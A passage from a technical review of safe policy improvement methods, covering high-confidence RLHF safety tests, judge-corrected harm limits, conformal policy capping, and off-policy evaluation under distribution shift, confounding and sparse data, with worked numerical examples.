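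The zero point of the cost scale is arbitrary if the costs are learned only from comparisons, which determine just the difference between the costs of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every cost would predict the same comparisons but could make a model that passed the safety test fail it. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower the costs of harmless ones. HC-RLHF drops these terms, so a limit of zero has no clear meaning until someone checks it against answers that people have labelled.

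A candidate can also have an acceptable average cost while giving many bad answers. In the numerical example, the candidate passes comfortably, but if the costs are normally distributed, about 45% of its answers have a cost above zero.

The most direct remedy is to have people label the test answers. With 4,000 labels of "harmful" or "harmless" and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.7 percentage points. A candidate could pass a 5% limit if no more than 3.3% of its answers were labelled harmful. The bound would hold exactly for harm as the labellers judge it.

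Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a way to use fewer human labels. A language model judges a large set of answers, and people label a small set to measure how often the judge is wrong. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones. If α is the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers, the corresponding limit on the judge's flags is

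α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

For example, a judge that catches 30% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one would flag only 3% of answers from a model that is harmful 10% of the time. The model would pass a naive test with a 5% limit. Correcting for the harmful answers the judge misses lowers the limit to 1.5% (30% of 5%), so the model fails.

The test lowers this limit further to allow for uncertainty in the two rates. With TPR = 0.9, FPR = 0.1 and α = 25%, the corrected limit is 30%. If people label 100 answers, 25 of them harmful, and the judge labels 10,000, the model passes a 95% test only if the judge flags fewer than 25% of those 10,000, which corresponds to an estimated harm rate of 18.8%. A similar test using only the 100 human labels would require an estimated harm rate below about 17.9%, so even this fairly good judge helps only slightly. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty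 comes from the small number of human labels.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. It kept false passes near the intended 5% but did better than human labels alone only when the judge was reliable. They describe the guarantee as finite-sample, but the theorem contains an error term that disappears only as the data grow. They also acknowledge that the normal approximation can be imprecise for rare failures. The human labels should be for outputs of the candidate being tested, because training against a judge can change how often the judge is wrong.

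Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, address rare, severe harms, which may barely affect the average cost. They want the new model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost, a condition called stochastic dominance. In their experiments, their models were more harmless than Safe RLHF models and about as helpful. However, their training constraint doesn't enforce dominance, because it adds up the cost reductions across the distribution and ignores the increases. If the reference model always has a cost of 0, a new model with a cost of −1 for 99% of answers and 100 for the rest scores 0.99 on this measure, although its average cost is slightly higher and its worst answers are far worse.

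A Seldonian test can instead bound the share of answers that exceed a threshold for severe harm, but this takes a lot of data. If none of 4,000 test answers exceeds the threshold, the 90% upper confidence bound on that share is still about 0.06%, or nearly 600 a day for a service that gives a million answers a day.

### Limiting a policy that already exists

When a candidate fails, HC-RLHF returns NSF, even if a slightly more cautious version would have passed. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, adjust a finished policy instead. The user supplies a safe policy π0, whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and an optimized policy π1, which can come from any training method. The system then uses the policy

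π_β(a|x) = min{ π1(a|x), β · π0(a|x) } / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The cap β limits how much more likely an action can become relative to the safe policy. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the optimized policy.

Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Safe policy | Optimized policy | With β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 20% | 50% |
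| Better | 9% | 30% | 45% |
| Harmful | 1% | 50% | 5% |

To apply the cap, the system draws an answer from the optimized policy. It keeps the standard answer every time, the better one 60% of the time and the harmful one 4% of the time. If it discards an answer, it draws again, so it needs 2.5 draws on average. Mixing the two policies in fixed proportions, as high-confidence policy improvement does, would give the better answer only 11% of the time at the same 5% rate of harm. The cap works well here because the harmful answer's probability rose the most.

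The method chooses β from logged data on the safe policy. It starts near zero and raises β as long as

Σ w̃ᵢ · ℓᵢ + w̃_max · ℓ_max ≤ α,

where ℓᵢ is the loss in record i and the w̃ are importance weights scaled to add up to 1. The last term adds an imaginary record with the largest possible loss and weight, as a precaution about the next action. If 1,000 records match the safe policy's probabilities exactly and α is 5%, the method stops at a β of about 1.68, which gives a 4.6% rate of harm.

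The theorem says that the expected loss is at most

α + max( α, ℓ_max − α ) · ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced. With one more harmful answer in the example's log in place of a standard one, β would be about 1.45. The exact weights are too expensive to compute over several rounds of improvement, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and the theorem doesn't fully cover the version they ran.

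### Two ways to control risk

The conformal guarantee and the Seldonian guarantee treat unlucky data differently. Write R(D) for the expected loss of the policy that an algorithm returns from data set D. Ignoring the ε term, the two guarantees are

Seldonian: Pr( R(D) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ
Conformal: E[ R(D) ] ≤ α.

When α and δ are both 5%, an algorithm that returns a policy with a 1% loss from 90% of data sets and one with a 41% loss from the other 10% satisfies the conformal guarantee, because its average loss is 5%. But it exceeds the 5% limit twice as often as the Seldonian guarantee allows. Another algorithm might return a policy with a 5% loss from 95% of data sets and one that always causes harm from the rest. It satisfies the Seldonian guarantee, although its average loss is 9.75%.

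A company that repeats the procedure for hundreds of similar products may care most about the average loss. A hospital that will adopt one policy for years has more reason to want the Seldonian guarantee. It could get such a guarantee from the conformal method by setting a much lower limit on the average loss. If that average is at most 0.25%, Markov's inequality implies that the loss exceeds 5% for at most one data set in twenty.

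Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. The first removes doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. It uses a related conformal method that sets a threshold for keeping claims but doesn't change the policy. Over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims stayed at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as its competitors, and often many more. Part of the difference arises because one competitor gives a stronger, high-probability guarantee.

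In the second experiment, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. Some records were artificially made off limits. The cap kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, sometimes below that of the unrestricted algorithm.

The third experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to improve artificial sequences that imitate the structure of biological design problems. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. With tolerances above 60%, the capped model found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A 60% tolerance is reasonable when failures only waste computation, but not when they harm people. None of the three experiments tested the cap on harmful chatbot answers.

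### Few other uses so far

HC-RLHF is still unusual, since few papers published in 2025 and 2026 apply a Seldonian test or a high-confidence off-policy bound to a language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) cites HC-RLHF as the Seldonian follow-up to Safe RLHF, but its own method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), despite its similar name, limits the expected cost with a training penalty. The most similar work is *C-SafeGen* (2026), which computes an upper bound on a system's risk of unsafe output that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It also certifies sets of configurations while limiting the probability of any false certification.

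*InvEvolve* (2026) applies confidence intervals to inventory management policies that a language model writes. The method replays these policies on past data to select which to use.

Importance weighting is difficult for whole answers because a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the squared ratio between two models' token probabilities averages 1.05, the mean squared weight of a 500-token answer is about 39 billion. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) avoids this by evaluating only two choices per turn, which tool to use and which style to answer in. It estimates the old system's probabilities, cuts off weights above 50 and computes bootstrap intervals. It does not claim that its estimates of long-term value are unbiased.

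Other methods avoid importance weights. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) matches a new model's answers to human-labelled answers from an old one by similarity of meaning. For language models that take actions in an outside environment, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a learned model of that environment to simulate what the new model would do. Both methods risk modelling errors that importance sampling avoids.

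*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) deals with logs in which the choice of model is related to the outcome, as when users bring harder problems to a stronger model. Its method can generate a new answer from any model for any logged prompt, but must first estimate how good each answer would be. The paper concludes from its coding test that choosing between model families for deployment would still require a live randomized trial.

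## When the logged data misrepresent deployment

Every guarantee so far assumes that the log describes the conditions the new policy will meet. When it doesn't, collecting more data can make a bad policy more likely to pass the safety test, because the margin shrinks around the wrong value. The log alone is often not enough to detect the problem, so each repair needs an assumption from outside the data.

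### Environments that change

Suppose a new treatment's success rate fell steadily from 90% to 50% while a hospital was collecting records, and the current treatment has always worked for 60% of patients. The new treatment averages 70% over the whole log, so it passes the safety test if there are enough records. But it works for only 50% of patients by the time the hospital adopts it. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2015 that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day to limit this problem. Daily retraining keeps the data recent, but each test has less data if the company discards older records.

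Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecast a policy's future performance instead of averaging its past performance. Their algorithm, SPIN, tests a candidate policy in five steps:

1. For each logged trajectory, estimate by per-decision importance sampling how the candidate would have performed at that time.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates by least squares, with time as the only input.
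3. Extend the curve to the future trajectory of interest.
4. Flip the sign of each estimate's distance from the curve at random, refit the curve, and repeat many times to see how much the forecast varies. (Statisticians call this the wild bootstrap.) Use the result to compute a lower bound on the candidate's future performance.
5. Compute an upper bound on the baseline's future performance in the same way, and adopt the candidate only if its lower bound is higher.

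Each bound gets half the error probability. In the hospital example, a straight line through the estimates would forecast a success rate just under 50%, and the new treatment would fail the safety test. The usual tests correspond to fitting a horizontal line.

The forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Chandak and colleagues assume that every policy's performance follows a fixed set of smooth functions of time, such as sine waves, plus independent noise. Sudden breaks violate this assumption, such as when a robot is damaged or gets new sensors. The method also assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause the changes, which excludes cases like a drug that breeds resistance. Even when these assumptions hold, the intervals reach their stated confidence level only as the number of trajectories grows without limit. The guarantee also covers one chosen future trajectory rather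 than the whole period of use.

A limit on how fast the environment changes would be a more natural assumption, but it is too weak to help. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and the next-state probabilities for any action change by at most 0.001 in total from one trajectory to the next. Chandak and colleagues prove that a policy's performance can then change by up to

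γ · 0.001 / (1 − γ)² = 0.38

per trajectory. Discounted totals lie between −20 and 20, so after about 105 trajectories this limit no longer excludes anything.

In the 2020 experiments, SPIN and a test that ignores change both started from a policy that was nearly optimal at first. In one simulator, the policy recommended products to a user whose interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method adopted a policy worse than the baseline; the allowed rate was 5%.

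| Speed of change | SPIN | Test that ignores change | No safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test, which ignores change, failed most often when change was slow. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast changes make the estimates more variable, which widens the confidence intervals, so the algorithm keeps the baseline more often. Gradual change is therefore no reason to dismiss the problem. SPIN's own error rate exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds. SPIN relies on an approximate bootstrap and reuses old test data, so it reduces the error rate but doesn't strictly control it. When nothing changed (speed 0), SPIN improved on the baseline by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test.

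The second simulator modeled diabetes treatment for a patient whose insulin sensitivity changed over time. Performance in this simulator doesn't always follow the kind of curve SPIN assumes, but SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5%. The ordinary test produced a similar average gain but accepted worse policies much more often.

### Populations that change

A classifier can violate a fairness constraint after deployment because the mix of people has changed, even if nobody's behavior has. Suppose a classifier's false positive rate for women must stay below 20%, and the rate is 10% for women from cities and 30% for women from rural areas. If 70% of the women with a negative true label in the training data come from cities, the overall rate is 16%, and the classifier passes the safety test with enough data. If only 30% of such women come from cities after deployment, the rate is 24%, which is over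 the limit.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, correct for this with importance weights on people instead of actions. Their method, Shifty, multiplies each record by

φ(t) = (share of group t after deployment) / (share of group t in the training data),

where both shares are among the people the constraint covers. In the example, city women get a weight of 0.3/0.7 and rural women 0.7/0.3, and the weighted false positive rate is 24%. A Seldonian test on the weighted records would therefore reject the classifier.

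Users who don't know the future proportions can give a range for each group. Shifty then computes the upper bound for every mix within the ranges and uses the highest. Because it uses the highest bound, Shifty doesn't need to divide δ, as with RobinHood's bound on the best result any policy could achieve for a group. If the rural share could be from 30% to 45%, the worst false positive rate is 19%, and the classifier can still pass. If the share could reach 60%, the worst rate is 22%.

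The guarantee depends on the user choosing the right groups and ranges, and on people within each group staying the same in every other respect. If a recession changes which rural women apply, the weights correct the group's share but not its false positive rate.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on income data from the 1994 US census and on the Brazilian student records from the *Science* study. They report that existing methods sometimes broke their fairness constraints after the population changed, while Shifty's models did not, and that Shifty lost no accuracy when there was enough training data. They created the changes by resampling a fixed population, so Shifty's assumptions held exactly. The experiments therefore test the algorithm but not whether changes in real populations satisfy those assumptions.

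Two groups later re-examined the results. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original code with small adjustments. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, put a "not" sign in their title's replication label, which suggests they couldn't confirm everything. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compared Shifty with its own method, which adjusts the training data before fitting a model. Both methods improved on a standard fairness method, but adjusting the data gave fairer models with similar or higher accuracy, even though Shifty received the exact deployment distribution. The paper attributes this to Shifty choosing among models already trained on the original data. A user could combine the methods by training on adjusted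 data and then applying Shifty's test.

Outcome rates within a group can change too. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that the effect depends on the definition of fairness. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both of two groups. Half of each group would repay, so the approval rate is 50% for both. If the share who would repay falls to 30% in one group, its approval rate falls to

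0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

The error rates haven't changed, so equalized odds still holds, but the approval rates now differ by 12 percentage points. The paper proves that, apart from degenerate cases, no useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change. Its correction method estimates the new outcome rates from recent applicants and adjusts the approval thresholds. The method doesn't require repayment data for those applicants, but it assumes that, within each group, the classifier's scores for people with the same outcome are distributed as before.

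### Effects that appear later

A constraint on predictions or approvals can also hold while the decisions hurt people years later. Suppose a bank approves 40% of applicants in each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. In one group, 30% of the approved applicants default. If repaying a loan raises a person's savings rate by 2 percentage points and defaulting lowers it by 8, the average savings rate of borrowers in that group falls by 1 percentage point.

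Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, put the later outcome into the constraint. Their algorithm, ELF, uses records of what happened to people after an older classifier made a prediction about them. If I is the later outcome, such as the savings rate after two years, the constraint for group A is

g(θ) = τ − E[ I | group A ],

where τ is the lowest acceptable average, for example the average under the old classifier. ELF estimates the expectation for a new classifier by importance sampling, with predictions as the actions. The rest is the usual Seldonian procedure, with one constraint per group if the user wants to protect several.

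ELF requires the old classifier to have made its predictions partly at random. It also assumes that a given prediction about a person has the same effect whichever classifier makes it. This is plausible when a bank changes a few decisions, but less so when it doubles its lending in a small town, because the additional loans may change prices and jobs for everyone there.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on U.S. foster care records, using classifiers that predicted whether young people leaving care would find full-time work. In 500 trials with an allowed error rate of 10% for each constraint, ELF never returned a model that violated a constraint. It returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records and returned one 91% of the time with 4,096. Its accuracy at 1,000 records was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the alternatives, and the gap narrowed with more data. Methods that enforced ordinary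 fairness definitions always violated the constraint for Black youths and often violated the one for white youths.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Weber and colleagues simulated the delayed outcome as a weighted sum of the prediction (0 or 1) and random noise whose average depended only on race. The constraint therefore amounted to giving each group at least as many positive predictions as the old classifier did. The competing methods received no information about delayed outcomes, so nothing in them enforced this requirement. The experiment shows that ELF can use records to enforce a constraint on delayed outcomes, but not how well it would work when decisions really affect people's lives.

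Waiting for delayed outcomes also makes the log older. A bank that measures savings after two years can only test a new classifier on applicants from at least two years ago. As Weber and colleagues point out, decisions may not affect people now as they did a decade ago, and ELF does not protect against such changes.

### Unrecorded action probabilities

If nobody recorded the behavior policy's action probabilities, as is usual with doctors' decisions and was the case in the 2025 health-coaching study, the user has to work with an estimate π̂b and computes

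estimated weight = true weight × Π_t [ πb(a_t|s_t) / π̂b(a_t|s_t) ].

If the logging policy's true probability of taking an action is 0.5 but the estimate is 0.4, the importance weight for that step is 25% too high. The same error at five steps makes the trajectory's weight about three times too high.

Errors for different actions only partly cancel. The table shows the average estimated weight, which should be 1, for the two-action example where the evaluation policy picks action 1 with probability 0.9. If every trajectory has the same return, the performance estimate is the true value multiplied by this average.

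| Estimated probability of action 1 | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.48 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.94 |
| 0.40 | 1.21 | 2.58 | 44 |

An error of two percentage points in the probability nearly doubles or halves the estimated return over 20 steps. If every return is 0.3 and the user estimates the probability at 0.48, the estimated return converges to 0.58, and the policy passes a floor of 0.5 with enough data. Chandak and colleagues warn that using estimated probabilities may make their test accept a worse policy more often.

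Users can check whether the average weight is close to 1. With 10,000 trajectories of 5 steps, an average of 1.18 would stand out. But with 1,000 trajectories of 20 steps, the average weight has a standard error of at least 4.4, so the check can't detect an error that doubles the estimate. An average close to 1 also doesn't prove that the probabilities are right, because errors in different states can offset each other.

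The best fix is to record the action probabilities when the system acts. If that is no longer possible, the user can estimate them on separate data and allow for the error. If the true probability of every logged action is at most 1.05 times its estimate, dividing each weight by 1.05^T, where T is the number of steps, keeps a lower bound valid. This reduces the estimate by 22% for 5 steps and by 62% for 20. The user still has to justify the 1.05, and the correction assumes that the doctors' choices depended only on what they recorded.

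### Hidden causes

Doctors often act on things they see but don't write down. Suppose a hospital has records of 12,000 patients. Half of them are frail, which the doctors can see but the records don't show. The doctors don't know that a drug lowers every patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and they give it mainly to patients who seem strong enough to tolerate it.

| Patients | Drug | Number | Survived |
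|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Yes | 4,000 | 3,400 (85%) |
| Robust | No | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) |
| Frail | Yes | 2,000 | 500 (25%) |
| Frail | No | 4,000 | 1,400 (35%) |

Without the column for frailty, the records show that 65% of treated patients and 55% of untreated patients survived. In fact, 55% would survive if everyone got the drug and 65% if nobody did. Under current practice, 60% survive. For the policy "treat everyone", each treated patient has weight 2, the importance sampling estimate is 0.65, and Maurer and Pontil's 95% lower bound is about 0.625. The policy therefore passes a safety test that requires a survival rate of at least 0.60, even though 5 more patients in every 100 would die than under current practice.

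The recorded probabilities are correct here, since half the patients got the drug and the weights use that figure. The importance sampling proof still fails because, among patients with identical records, the choice of drug is related to how they would have fared anyway. Statisticians call this kind of hidden influence an unobserved confounder. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that even automated systems in technology companies sometimes act on information they don't log.

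No method can evaluate a policy if hidden causes can have unlimited influence. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that, for two patients with the same record, the odds of getting the drug differ by at most a factor of Γ. A Γ of 1 means no hidden influence. In the example, the odds are 2 to 1 for robust patients and 1 to 2 for frail ones, so Γ is 4.

With this limit, the user can compute the worst case. Half the patients got the drug, and 65% of them survived. The other half didn't get it, and their survival rate with the drug is unknown. The lowest rate consistent with Γ is

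0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35 · Γ),

which is 0.65 for Γ = 1 and 0.32 for Γ = 4. Averaging the two halves gives a lower limit of 0.48 on survival under "treat everyone", so the policy now fails. The true value, 0.55, is above this limit, as it should be.

Users can also calculate how large Γ would have to be to overturn a result. In the example, the lower limit falls below 0.60 once Γ exceeds about 1.5, so a doctor who thinks frailty could easily double the odds of treatment should reject the policy. Namkoong and colleagues also give a simpler bound, which divides every non-negative weighted return by Γ. This bound would fall below 0.60 at a Γ of only 1.08, because it allows for hidden influence even on patients whose outcome with the drug is known.

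A hidden factor does much more damage when it influences many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues describe a problem in which half the patients have a good outcome whatever actions are taken, but a hidden factor makes both a good outcome and action 1 more likely. With Γ = 2 and 10 steps, patients with a good outcome are 32 times as likely to have received action 1 at every step as patients with a bad one. Importance sampling then estimates a success rate of 97% for always taking action 1 and 3% for never taking it, although both true rates are 50%.

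Their main method therefore assumes that hidden causes affect only one decision and that the user knows which. They argue that this is realistic for sepsis, where an emergency doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded illnesses but later treatment follows standard protocols. In a sepsis simulation with a true Γ of 5, their bounds showed that giving antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The simpler bound no longer supported that conclusion once the assumed Γ reached 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children with a true Γ of 2, ordinary off-policy evaluation ranked the worse of two policies higher, and the new bounds showed that hidden causes could explain its apparent advantage.

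Γ can't be estimated from the log, so someone who knows how the decisions were made has to choose it. The worst-case limit also isn't a confidence bound, so a safety test would need an additional margin for sampling error. Namkoong and colleagues prove that their estimate converges as the data grow if the model they fit is correct. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) addresses the harder problem of learning a policy from confounded data.

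### Too few relevant patients

A large hospital database may contain very few patients whose whole treatment matches a new policy. The sepsis data that Satija and colleagues used covered 20,954 patients. Suppose a new policy always recommends one treatment in each state, and doctors chose that treatment half the time. About 650 patients would match the policy for 5 steps, 20 for 10 steps and 5 for 12 steps. All other patients get weight zero, so the effective sample size can't be larger than the number of matching patients.

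An exact bound on ordinary importance sampling remains valid here, and the algorithm returns No Solution Found. Approximate methods are more dangerous. If the new policy's true survival rate is 80%, there is a 33% chance that all 5 matching patients survived. Weighted importance sampling would then estimate survival at 100%, and bootstrapping would also give a lower bound of 100%, because every matching patient it can draw survived.

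Citing a 2019 guide to reinforcement learning in healthcare by Gottesman and colleagues, Namkoong and colleagues note that policies are difficult to evaluate when they differ too much from what doctors did. In their own sepsis simulation, doctors chose the best treatment 85% of the time after the first step, so about half the records matched the best policy for the remaining four steps. They still found too little overlap for reliable estimates beyond 10 steps.

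A hospital can report the effective sample size with every estimate and search only for policies close to current practice, for example by using mixed policies or SPIBB. But a treatment plan that differs from current practice at every step needs new data, no matter how many patients are in the database.

A few false records can also make the test give the wrong result, especially if they have large importance weights. Limiting the weights reduces the effect of each record.
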